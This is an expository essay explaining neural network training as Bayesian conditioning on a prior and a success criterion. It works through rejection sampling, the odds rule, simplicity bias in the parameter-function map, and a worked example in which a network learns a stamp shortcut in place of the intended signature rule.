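# Training as conditioning: predicting which models training yields from a prior and a success criterion

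## Training described as conditioning

Most current AI systems run on neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one of the network's processing units influences another. Programmers don't write these numbers by hand; training finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes on its examples, to improve its performance. For the largest systems, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the network further, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others.

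Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but they don't directly choose the model that results. One way to predict it is conditioning, a standard operation in probability theory. This method starts with a probability distribution over every model that training could return, rules out the models that fail the success criterion used in training, and looks at how the remaining probability is distributed. A "model" here is one fully specified candidate, such as a network with every parameter fixed, so two networks with the same layout and different weights are two models.

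### Why fitting the data leaves so much open

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random parameter values, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes much less computation than using all of them. In the simplest case, training continues until the model labels every training example correctly, which is called zero training error.

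A trained model should generalize, meaning that it should perform well on inputs that were not among the training examples. Zero training error doesn't guarantee this. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so an enormous number of different models fit the same examples perfectly but disagree on other inputs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier experiment in which image networks reached zero training error even after the experimenters replaced the correct labels with random ones, with only a moderate increase in computation. A network that can memorize random labels could presumably memorize the correct ones too, without learning anything that carries over to new images, but this mostly doesn't happen. So something besides the training data favors some of the models that fit over others, and the conditioning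 description represents this bias as part of the starting distribution.

### Bayes' rule for a pass-or-fail criterion

The starting distribution is the prior. Mingard and colleagues define their prior by repeatedly drawing a network's parameters at random from a simple distribution, of the kind used to initialize networks before training, and recording which input-output function the network computes. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and some functions appear far more often than others. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is its long-run frequency.

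Next comes the success criterion, which is whatever decides which models training keeps or favors. It could be zero training error, low loss, high reward or a passed exam. In Bayesian statistics the corresponding quantity is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data S on the supposition that f is the true function. When the criterion is pass-or-fail, the likelihood P(S | f) has only two values: 1 if f gives the right answer on every training example, and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the distribution over models once the criterion has done its work:

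$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that pass. Statisticians call it the evidence, or the marginal likelihood. When the likelihood is always 0 or 1, applying the formula means removing every function that fails and dividing the prior probability of each remaining function by P(S), so that the probabilities again sum to one.

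Conditioning is one case of a general idea of selection that also applies outside machine learning. In *The Nature of Selection* (1995), the population geneticist George Price sought a single definition that would cover breeding, the survival of firms and the picking of apples from a crate. He described a set of items before selection and a matching set after it, where each item has an amount that selection may raise or lower. Picking out a subset reduces the amount to zero for some items. Conditioning on a pass-or-fail test does this with probability as the amount, so models that fail end up with probability zero. Price also allowed the items themselves to change, since offspring differ from their parents, but conditioning only keeps models unchanged or eliminates them. Gradient descent, however, alters one network thousands of times. The conditioning description is therefore a claim about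 which models training produces and how often, not about the steps in between.

### Guess-and-check

There is one training method for which the description is exactly true. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, called it a guess-and-check optimizer, and it goes like this:

1. Draw a model at random from the prior, without reference to the training data.
2. Test it on the training examples.
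3. If it gets them all right, stop and return it. Otherwise throw it away and go back to the first step.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, point out that this procedure is a form of rejection sampling, an old technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Its output follows the posterior exactly. If a single draw passes with probability p = P(S), the procedure returns a given passing model f on its first draw with probability P(f), on its second with probability (1 − p) × P(f), because the first draw has to fail, on its third with probability (1 − p)² × P(f), and so on. These probabilities sum to P(f)/p, which is the posterior probability of f.

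By the same argument, the procedure needs 1/p draws on average, and p can be extremely small. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) sample networks until a fixed number have reached zero training error, then use the number of draws to estimate how hard the data are to fit by chance. Their training sets had at most 32 examples, in two classes. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) call anything much larger infeasible, since the computation needed grows quickly with the number of examples and classes.

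Guess-and-check serves as a reference case because its results depend only on the prior and the success criterion. Nobody trains a useful system this way. Whether gradient descent picks models in roughly the same proportions is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

### A rule and a shortcut

A small example with invented numbers shows how the posterior changes as data come in. Suppose the task is to answer yes if a scanned page is signed and no otherwise. In the training set, every signed page also has an office stamp and no unsigned page does, so "Is there a signature?" and "Is there a stamp?" have the same answer on every training example. The developers intend the first rule, and the second is what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails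 to transfer to harder conditions.

Suppose the intended rule has prior probability 0.001 and the shortcut has 0.004, perhaps because a stamp is large and inky and more parameter settings respond to it. The remaining 0.995 belongs to models whose answers don't depend on signatures or stamps. Each of these models gives a fixed but arbitrary pattern of yes and no answers. The prior is spread evenly over all such patterns, so on any new page half of these models give the right answer by chance.

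Each training label therefore halves the crowd's share of the original probability and leaves the two rules' shares unchanged. After ten labels, the crowd's share is 0.995/1024, or about 0.00097, and the two rules still have 0.001 and 0.004. Dividing each of the three shares by their total, 0.00597, gives the posterior. After twenty labels, the crowd's share of the original probability is about one millionth.

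| | Prior | After 10 labels | After 20 labels | After 20 labels and one signed page without a stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.1% | 17% | 20% | 99.95% |
| Shortcut | 0.4% | 67% | 80% | 0% |
| Arbitrary answers | 99.5% | 16% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

A good deal happens in the first ten labels. Two rules that began with half a percent between them come to hold more than four fifths of the probability, because nearly everything else has failed. Guess-and-check would take about 167 draws on average to find a passing model at that point, and about 200 after twenty labels. (If the prior held only arbitrary patterns, twenty labels would take about a million draws.)

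Going from ten labels to twenty raises the probability of the intended rule only from 17% to 20%. Even a million more pages of the same kind would leave it at 20%, because the signature rule and the stamp rule give the same label on every such page. A single signed page with no stamp, labeled yes, rules out the stamp shortcut. If the clerk who prepared the data had mislabeled that page as a no, it would have ruled out the intended rule instead, because a strict pass-or-fail criterion makes no allowance for errors in the data.

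### The odds rule

The ratio that refuses to move is the most useful thing in the example. For two models f and g that both pass, the likelihoods are both 1 and the evidence is the same number, so both cancel:

$$\frac{P(f \mid S)}{P(g \mid S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

Conditioning doesn't change the odds between two models that meet the criterion equally well. Mingard and colleagues likewise observe that, among functions that fit a fixed training set, all the variation in posterior probability comes from the prior. The rule also holds when the criterion is graded rather than pass/fail, as long as the two models get the same grade.

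Conditioning preserves the odds between individual models that pass, but the odds between groups can change. The arbitrary models together fell from 99.5% of the probability to almost nothing because half of those remaining failed at each label. Any one of them that passes all twenty labels still has the same odds against the shortcut as it had at the start. Predictions are usually about groups, such as "models that detect stamps" by any method, and the odds between groups shift according to how much of each group's prior probability is on models that pass.

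Price compares selection to a prospector who picks ore samples by their visible gold. If gold and silver occur together in the ore, the prospector also brings home silver without looking for it. Training similarly selects models by their answers on the training examples. How this affects a model's other properties, including what it will do with an unstamped page, depends on how those properties and the answers occurred together in the prior. By Price's equation for selection, the average of any property changes by its covariance with the amount selected, divided by the average amount selected. In the signature example, no developer asked for stamp detection, but ten labels raise the share of models that detect stamps from 0.4% to 67%.

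Someone might object that learning theory promises better than this, and that enough data ought to lead to the true rule whatever the prior. There is such a promise, and it's worth seeing exactly what it covers. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a model drawn from the posterior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, err on less than a fraction ε of new inputs once the number of training examples exceeds

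$$\frac{-\log \tilde{p} + 3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where p̃ is the prior probability of drawing a model equivalent to the true rule. The idea of the proof comes straight from guess-and-check. The procedure should try no more than about 1/p̃ models before it hits one that works, so in effect it chooses from a list of that length, and the data needed to choose safely from a list grow only with the logarithm of its length. With p̃ = 0.001, an error rate below 10% at 90% confidence takes about 160 examples. Make the true rule a thousand times less probable and the figure rises to only about 230. A low prior is cheap to overcome, by this measure.

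But the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training inputs. If one page in a thousand from that source has a signature and no stamp, the shortcut errs on a tenth of a percent of pages, which easily satisfies the theorem. A random batch of 160 pages has about an 85% chance of containing no such page. The theorem is consistent with the odds rule, because data eliminate models in proportion to how often those models are wrong on the data's own source, and have no effect on a difference that never appears there. When the difference concerns a system's goal, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but generalizes wrongly to new data.

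### The steps of a prediction

The signature example was easy because its numbers were simply given, whereas each number for a real training run has to be justified. The first step is to say whether a probability like 0.001 is a frequency over random draws of parameters or a person's uncertainty about a training run that will happen once. The next is to specify the space of models and the prior over it. In the example, the prior was just assumed to favor stamps over signatures by four to one. The third step is to state the criterion as it actually operates in training, which may differ from how the developers would describe it. One can then use the prior and the criterion to work out which groups of successful models hold most of the posterior. This calculation describes guess-and-check exactly, so a further step is to check whether the optimizer in use selects models in the same way.

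People usually want to go a step further and know how the surviving models work inside and what goals, if any, they have. This is more complicated for today's AI assistants because their post-training starts from a pre-trained network, so the prior for post-training is a product of pre-training.

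## Deciding what the probabilities refer to

After twenty labels, the signature rule in the scanned-page example had a posterior probability of 20% and the stamp shortcut had 80%. The 20% could mean three things. It could be a frequency, meaning that if the developers repeated the training many times, one run in five would return a network that looks for signatures. It could be a credence, an observer's confidence that one particular run will return such a network. Or it could describe the uncertainty of a Bayesian learner, an idealized reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule, about whether the labels follow signatures or stamps. These meanings are easy to confuse because Bayes' rule has the same form for each, but they lead to different predictions.

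### Frequency, credence and a learner's uncertainty

Mingard and colleagues use probabilities that are frequencies, not degrees of belief. For a typical experiment, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks on one training set, starting each from new random parameters. They discarded the runs that didn't reach zero training error within a set limit and counted how often each function turned up among the rest. The counts estimate the share of possible starting points that lead to each function, which is the size of its "basin of attraction". The posterior they compare this with is also a frequency, namely how often each function turns up among random parameter draws that happen to fit the data.

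A frequency depends on what counts as a repetition. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image networks that differed in their initial parameters, in the order of their training examples, or in the examples themselves. The choice can change the frequency a lot. Suppose half of the training sets the office might have put together include a signed page without a stamp, and nearly every run on those sets returns the signature rule. The rule's frequency is then about 60% across training sets and starting points, but 20% for the set the office actually has. For a company's largest systems, nearly all the repetitions are hypothetical, because the company trains each system only once.

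An observer can have a credence about a single run, without any repetitions. Someone who knows that the frequency of signature detectors is 20%, and knows nothing else about a run, would sensibly be 20% confident that it will yield one. But the credence can differ from the frequency. If the observer tests the finished network on a signed page without a stamp, the credence moves to almost 0 or almost 1, while the frequency stays the same. The observer might also not know the frequency. If 20% and 60% seem equally likely, the credence is 40%, which isn't the frequency in either case. If a first run then yields a signature detector, the credence for a second run rises to 50%, because the result is evidence for the higher frequency. An observer who already knew the frequency would have no reason to change their credence for the second run.

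The learner's uncertainty is instead about the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produces the inputs and their labels. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, considers a posterior over the unknown parameters of this process. A learner with that posterior should average the predictions of all the candidate processes, weighted by their probabilities. This Bayesian model average has the lowest expected loss on new data, given what the learner knows. It predicts the label on the next page, but implies nothing about which network a training run will return.

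Suppose the developers train one network and copy it to fifty branches of the office, and the posterior is 20% signature and 80% stamp. Then there is an 80% chance that all fifty branches reject every signed page that has no stamp, with no sign of doubt, and a 20% chance that none of them rejects any. A manager who takes the posterior as a learner's uncertainty will wrongly expect the program to give both answers some probability on these pages, so that a clerk can look at the doubtful cases. If she takes it as a frequency over branches, she'll wrongly expect about ten branches to handle the pages correctly.

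### One draw and the posterior average

Guess-and-check returns the first model that passes, which is a single draw from the posterior. A Bayesian learner would use all the passing models. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) compares the two for classification. The Gibbs error is the average error rate of a single draw, and the Bayes error is the error rate of a majority vote over the whole posterior. The Bayes error can't be more than twice the Gibbs error, because whenever the majority is wrong about an input, at least half of the individual draws are wrong too. The vote usually does much better than this bound, because the draws make mistakes on different inputs and the majority outvotes them.

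If the true function is itself a random draw from the prior, then for numerical predictions the posterior average has exactly half the average squared error of a single network sampled from the posterior. This is because, given the data, the true function and the sampled network are independent draws from the same posterior, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice that between one draw and the posterior average. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) uses this result to save computation.

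But averaging helps only when different models make mistakes on different inputs. On a signed page without a stamp, a single draw from the scanned-page posterior is wrong with probability 80%, so the majority vote is always wrong.

A single network can still output sensible probabilities, and Aitchison offers an explanation of why large language models do. Developers often train them on each example only once. Every batch is then a fresh sample from the data-generating process, so its loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, and standard training has the same objective as the Bayesian model average. He cites the pre-trained GPT-4, whose probabilities for the next piece of text were well calibrated. But the network is still one setting of the parameters, and the argument covers only inputs from the same source as the training data.

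### A prior that nobody holds

A statistician's prior is supposed to express what someone believes before seeing the data. The prior of a training process comes from the layout of the network and the distribution of its initial parameters, which engineers choose mostly because they make training work. No one at the office judged the stamp rule four times as plausible as the signature rule. The prior therefore need not be calibrated, meaning that the things it makes 80% probable need not turn out to be true 80% of the time.

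Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian learner converges to the truth except in a set of cases that has probability zero. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) explains that this probability is calculated from the learner's own prior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence when the prior is badly wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme example of a prior that puts all its probability on the value 0. A learner with this prior will never learn any other value, yet the theorem still holds because the prior gives every other value zero probability. The 2009 paper also cites work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in which even very natural priors lead to inconsistency. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* shows that Bayesian classification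 can be inconsistent when nothing in the model space correctly describes the process behind the data, and adds that people apply it under these conditions all the time.

So calibration has to be checked by experiment, and on familiar kinds of data it holds surprisingly well. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds and measured how often the two disagreed on new images. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. They proved that the two rates must be equal on average if the collection of runs is calibrated. For example, if 70% of runs answer yes on each of a set of inputs, and 70% of those inputs really are yes, then a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two random runs disagree with the same probability. They observed that collections of runs are roughly calibrated, but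 did not prove that they have to be.

A reply, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), found that calibration gets worse on inputs where the networks disagree more, and that it got markedly worse on a dataset that included images from a different source. This seriously limits the use of run frequencies as evidence about the truth, since one would most want to consult them when runs disagree or inputs are unfamiliar. On signed pages without stamps, two runs of the scanned-page training disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, but the average run is wrong 80% of the time.

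### Parameters, functions and algorithms

After interpreting the probabilities as frequencies, one still has to decide which trained networks count as the same result. At the finest level, two networks are the same only if every weight matches, which in practice never happens across two runs. Most differences in the weights don't matter. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs, so a layer of ten units has more than three million equivalent orderings.

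Grouping parameter settings by the outputs they produce gives a distribution over functions, such as the prior that Mingard and colleagues use. The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function it computes, and a function's probability is the total probability of the settings that map to it.

A function on every possible image is far too detailed to count in an experiment, so Mingard and colleagues identify a function, for a given training set, by the yes-or-no labels it gives to a small test set, usually of 100 items. They call this a coarse-graining. It still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions, but networks that differ only on other inputs count as the same function. If every test page has both a signature and a stamp or has neither, the signature rule and the shortcut are one function with a posterior probability of nearly 100%. A single signed but unstamped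 page in the test set would separate them into two functions, with probabilities of 20% and 80%.

Real networks show the same dependence on the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared 1,000 training runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On the standard validation images, accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would if each network made its errors independently. It varied considerably more on images from sources unlike the training data, which indicates genuine differences between the networks.

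Networks that compute the same function can differ in how they compute it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes simple networks that compute identical functions from different internal representations, and finds that they differ in how strongly noise disturbs them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers then replaced the activity of some units with the activity that a different input would have caused, and looked for the smallest set of units that would switch the answer more than 90% of the time. It took two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Training therefore had a single outcome, with frequency 100%, if the networks are classified by their outputs, but three outcomes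 if they are classified by circuit size.

It is less clear whether these are three algorithms. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits made of different parts can be functionally interchangeable, in which case counting circuits overstates the number of algorithms. The threshold also matters. In a study by He and colleagues, five language models that differed only in random seed each needed two components for a certain task, but at a stricter threshold of 95%, some needed two and others three. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats detecting whether two models share an interpretation as a research problem in its own right. So a probability over "algorithms" isn't well defined until someone specifies when two algorithms are the same.

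The level also affects which result looks most likely. Suppose all the networks that follow the signature rule use one algorithm, with probability 20%, and the stamp detectors use ten algorithms, with probability 8% each. The stamp shortcut is then the most probable function, at 80%, even though the most probable single algorithm detects signatures. Someone predicting how many pages the program will reject needs the probabilities of functions, compared on a test set that includes the difficult pages. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism behind good behavior needs the probabilities of algorithms.

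### The triviality objection

Any training process can easily be made to look Bayesian. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) studied deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. They start from the observation that if a distribution covers only parameter settings that fit the data equally well, using it as the prior gives the same distribution as the posterior. This happens because Bayes' rule multiplies every probability by the same likelihood and then rescales the total to one.

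For a pass-or-fail criterion, there is even some freedom left over. Let Q be any distribution over models that pass, R any distribution over models that fail, and w any number above 0 and up to 1. Conditioning the prior

$$P = wQ + (1-w)R$$

on success removes R and rescales what remains, which gives Q. Nothing in this argument depends on how training works. Q could come from gradient descent, or from a program that searches for the passing model with the worst performance on new data. Either way, there is a prior that makes the output an exact Bayesian posterior.

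Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the observation to conclude that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior learned from the data. They acknowledge that one could say such priors "trivialize Bayesian inference", because the prior and the posterior are identical. Wild and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ordinary ensembles are not Bayesian, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that the two conclusions don't conflict, because Wild and colleagues held the prior fixed. Whether the procedure is Bayesian can therefore depend on whether one may choose the prior after seeing the results.

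The objection is correct, so the claim "this training run sampled from a posterior" has no content for a single dataset unless something else determines the prior. Mingard and colleagues estimate the prior by drawing parameters at random, without reference to which functions training finds, so their comparison could have failed. Without such an independent measurement, the claim can still have content if it means that one prior, fixed in advance, accounts for the results under many different success criteria. A fixed prior predicts the results on the next dataset, while a prior adjusted for each dataset only records what happened there.

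### Testing for a common prior

Suppose the developers train many networks on a dataset S₁ and many on another dataset S₂, with the same layout and the same distribution of initial parameters. Let f and g be two functions that pass both criteria. If a single prior P is behind both sets of results, the odds rule applies to each of them:

$$\frac{P(f \mid S_1)}{P(g \mid S_1)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(f \mid S_2)}{P(g \mid S_2)}$$

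The middle term doesn't depend on either dataset, so the outer two must be equal. If f turns up three times as often as g after training on S₁ and half as often after training on S₂, the prior odds would have to be both 3:1 and 1:2, so no single prior fits both results. A more complicated prior wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the prior's shape. Chance could produce such a reversal in a dozen runs, but is very unlikely to with counts of 300 to 100 on one dataset and 100 to 200 on the other.

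The test also works when no dataset allows a direct comparison. If f and g have odds of 2:1 on one dataset, and g and h have odds of 3:1 on a second, then a common prior requires f and h to have odds of 6:1 on any third dataset that both pass. If there are finitely many functions, and training yields each with nonzero probability on every dataset it passes, then consistency around every such loop is enough to construct a common prior. Agreement on a few pairs is weaker evidence, since the remaining pairs could still conflict.

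In this test, a reversal of the odds counts against a common prior only if it occurs between individual functions, or between groups in which every member passes both criteria. Suppose stamp detectors have a prior probability of 0.006 and signature detectors 0.002, and all of them pass S₁, so the odds are 3:1. S₂ includes some square stamps, and five sixths of the stamp detectors fail it because they respond only to round ones. The signature detectors all pass. The stamp detectors' probability falls to 0.001, and the odds become 1:2 through ordinary conditioning on the same prior.

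An exact test is also very strict, and the prior could still be useful for a process that fails it. The odds of 3:1 and 1:2 differ by a factor of six. Mingard and colleagues calculate that, among functions that fit the training set, posterior probabilities can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, most predictions about which functions training will produce would still hold despite a sixfold error. But the error matters a great deal for two rules whose probabilities are as close as those of the signature and the stamp, where it would turn odds of 1:4 into 3:2.

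## Choosing the space of models and the prior

The test for a common prior works only on networks that have finished training. Predicting the result of training requires choosing a space of models and a prior over it beforehand. The choice of space matters because conditioning cannot yield a model outside it. For a neural network, the natural space is the set of all its parameter settings, and the natural prior is the distribution from which engineers draw the initial parameters.

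### From random parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, built an explanation of generalization on the prior over functions that the parameter-function map induces. If p(θ) is the probability density of a parameter setting θ, and N_θ is the function the network computes with it, then

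$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[N_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the setting θ yields f and 0 otherwise.

A flat distribution over parameters doesn't give a flat distribution over functions, as a single unit with three parameters shows. Suppose its inputs are x₁ = 1 if a page is signed and x₂ = 1 if it is stamped (otherwise 0), and it answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. The parameters w₁, w₂ and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With four kinds of page, there are 16 possible functions, so a flat distribution over functions would give each a probability of 6.25%. The actual probabilities are very different, and they change if a stamp produces an input of 2 instead of 1.

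| Function | Stamp input 1 | Stamp input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 27.1% | 22.9% |
| Always yes | 27.1% | 22.9% |
| Yes if signed | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Yes if stamped | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| Yes only if both | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Yes if exactly one | 0% | 0% |

"Always no" needs only a negative b and weights that don't overcome it, so both weights can vary widely. "Yes only if both" needs each weight to be too small to overcome b alone and the two together to be large enough, and few settings meet both conditions. No setting computes "exactly one". With the stronger stamp input, the stamp rule is five times as probable as the signature rule, although the distribution of the parameters is unchanged. A similar effect could explain the 4:1 odds in the scanned-page example.

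### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

In larger networks, the probabilities seem to follow a general pattern called simplicity bias, in which functions with short descriptions get far more probability than complex ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) developed the theory in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They measure the complexity of an output x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed general-purpose computer.

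Their derivation starts from any map that turns inputs into outputs. Someone who knows the map can run it on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities. A standard coding method then gives each output on the list a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output with probability 1/1024 gets 11 bits. The map and the codeword together identify the output. Therefore a probable output always has a short description, at least for someone who already has the map. If the map itself is simple compared with its typical outputs, having it saves little, and K(x) must be small too. Because no program can compute K(x) in general, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression algorithm and propose

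$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

where a and b depend on the map but not on the output. For a neural network, the inputs of the map are parameter settings and the outputs are functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this map is simple enough, since a short procedure can read the parameters, fill in the network and evaluate it on every input.

The formula gives an upper bound on a function's probability. A complex function therefore can't have high probability, but a simple function may have a probability far below the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since few inputs are simple, these outputs can't hold much of the total probability.

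More importantly, the argument doesn't prove there is any bias, since a flat distribution would also satisfy the upper bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues concede this, and claim only that a bias, if there is one, will follow the formula. Even that claim holds only under certain conditions. Dingle and colleagues tried a map defined by a random 32 × 32 matrix and found that more than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these favored outputs weren't especially simple. The derivation doesn't apply to this map because a random matrix takes a long description. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024), it is still an open question which systems show simplicity bias. The case for simplicity bias in neural networks therefore depends on experiments.

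### Counting Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a network small enough that they could count its functions. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single yes-or-no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions.

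The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings. The frequencies of the resulting functions closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1.1% divided by r. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts how many distinct pieces a compression algorithm needs to build the string of answers. Different distributions over the parameters gave almost the same curve. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can directly show only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

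This result doesn't yet show that the bias causes good generalization, because ordinary networks all have the bias and some other property they share might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units with the S-shaped tanh function in place of ReLU, and drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ between 1 and 8. As σ increases, the networks enter a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the bias toward simple functions weakens.

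The experimenters trained the networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance. On simple targets, networks with σ = 1 generalized much better than networks with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

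The surprising part is that the σ = 8 prior is still enormously biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and the total probability at each level of complexity is what matters for a typical draw. If a single function has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then

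$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The σ = 1 networks came close to this. With α = 0.9, the total probability grows about a thousandfold for every 100 bits of added complexity, even though the probability of an individual function falls about a thousandfold for every 11 bits. So a prior can make each simple function much more probable than each complex one and still mostly produce complex functions.

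Mingard and colleagues saw the same trend in networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, where a larger σ and more layers both led to worse generalization. They couldn't calculate the likelihoods for these datasets, so the support is indirect. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, one anonymous referee called the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic". They replied that it can express all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, which is the puzzle the paper addresses. That is a fair answer to the question of why networks generalize at all, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants the odds between two particular rules in a large network, since odds of 4:1 correspond to a difference of only two bits.

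### The architecture sets the level

The preferred complexity depends on ordinary design choices, not only on extreme settings such as σ = 8, where the bias is weak. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small architectures and measured how rapidly the resulting functions varied and how well they compressed. With ReLU units, virtually every random network computed a simple function, at any depth and any scale of the weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Normalizing the signals within a layer removed the effect of the weights' scale. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and multiplying signals together raised it. The number of units per layer made no difference.

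Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference for low frequencies, whose random functions look like white noise. They could train it but found it practically useless. Guess-and-check on it also failed to reproduce the good generalization that Chiang's group had reported for ordinary networks. Random search therefore needs a suitable prior to find functions that generalize, not just ones that fit the data.

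A bias toward low complexity doesn't suit every task. In one task, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of whole numbers by 10, 7 or 4, and the pattern changed faster with smaller divisors. The ReLU network reached perfect training accuracy on every version but generalized only with the divisor 10. Networks with some other activation functions generalized on all three versions when the experimenters scaled up the signals entering each unit, which shifts the bias toward more complex functions.

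Another task closely resembled the problem of the signature and the stamp. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of color, and either one was enough to predict the label during training. Networks with a preference for low complexity relied on the color. Networks learned the digit best when the preferred complexity was intermediate, and their accuracy on it fell when the preferred complexity was higher. An engineer can therefore change the prior odds between a shortcut and an intended rule without changing the data, though raising the preferred complexity too far favors functions that are neither.

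The same parts affect language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (pieces of text) from untrained copies of GPT-2, with new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly compressible, and replacing the activation function with tanh or sine made them less so.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang et al. (2025) searched for the activation function that generalizes best on each dataset. For image classification, a search starting from ReLU ended at a smooth variant very similar to one already in use, and accuracy barely improved. When the same networks predicted a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned functions did clearly better, and more complex models were more accurate. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed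 the gap. On one image dataset, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same measured complexity. A single complexity score therefore leaves out part of the prior, and two rules with equal scores could still have very different probabilities.

### Very wide networks

Counting random draws is hopeless for functions on thousands of images. There is a shortcut when the layers are extremely wide. In the limit of infinite width, with independent random parameters, the network's outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, known as a Gaussian process. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the density of the outputs y is

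$$p(y) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{\top} K^{-1} y\right)$$

where K is a matrix whose entries, called the kernel, give the covariance between the outputs for each pair of inputs. The architecture and the spread of the initial parameters determine the kernel.

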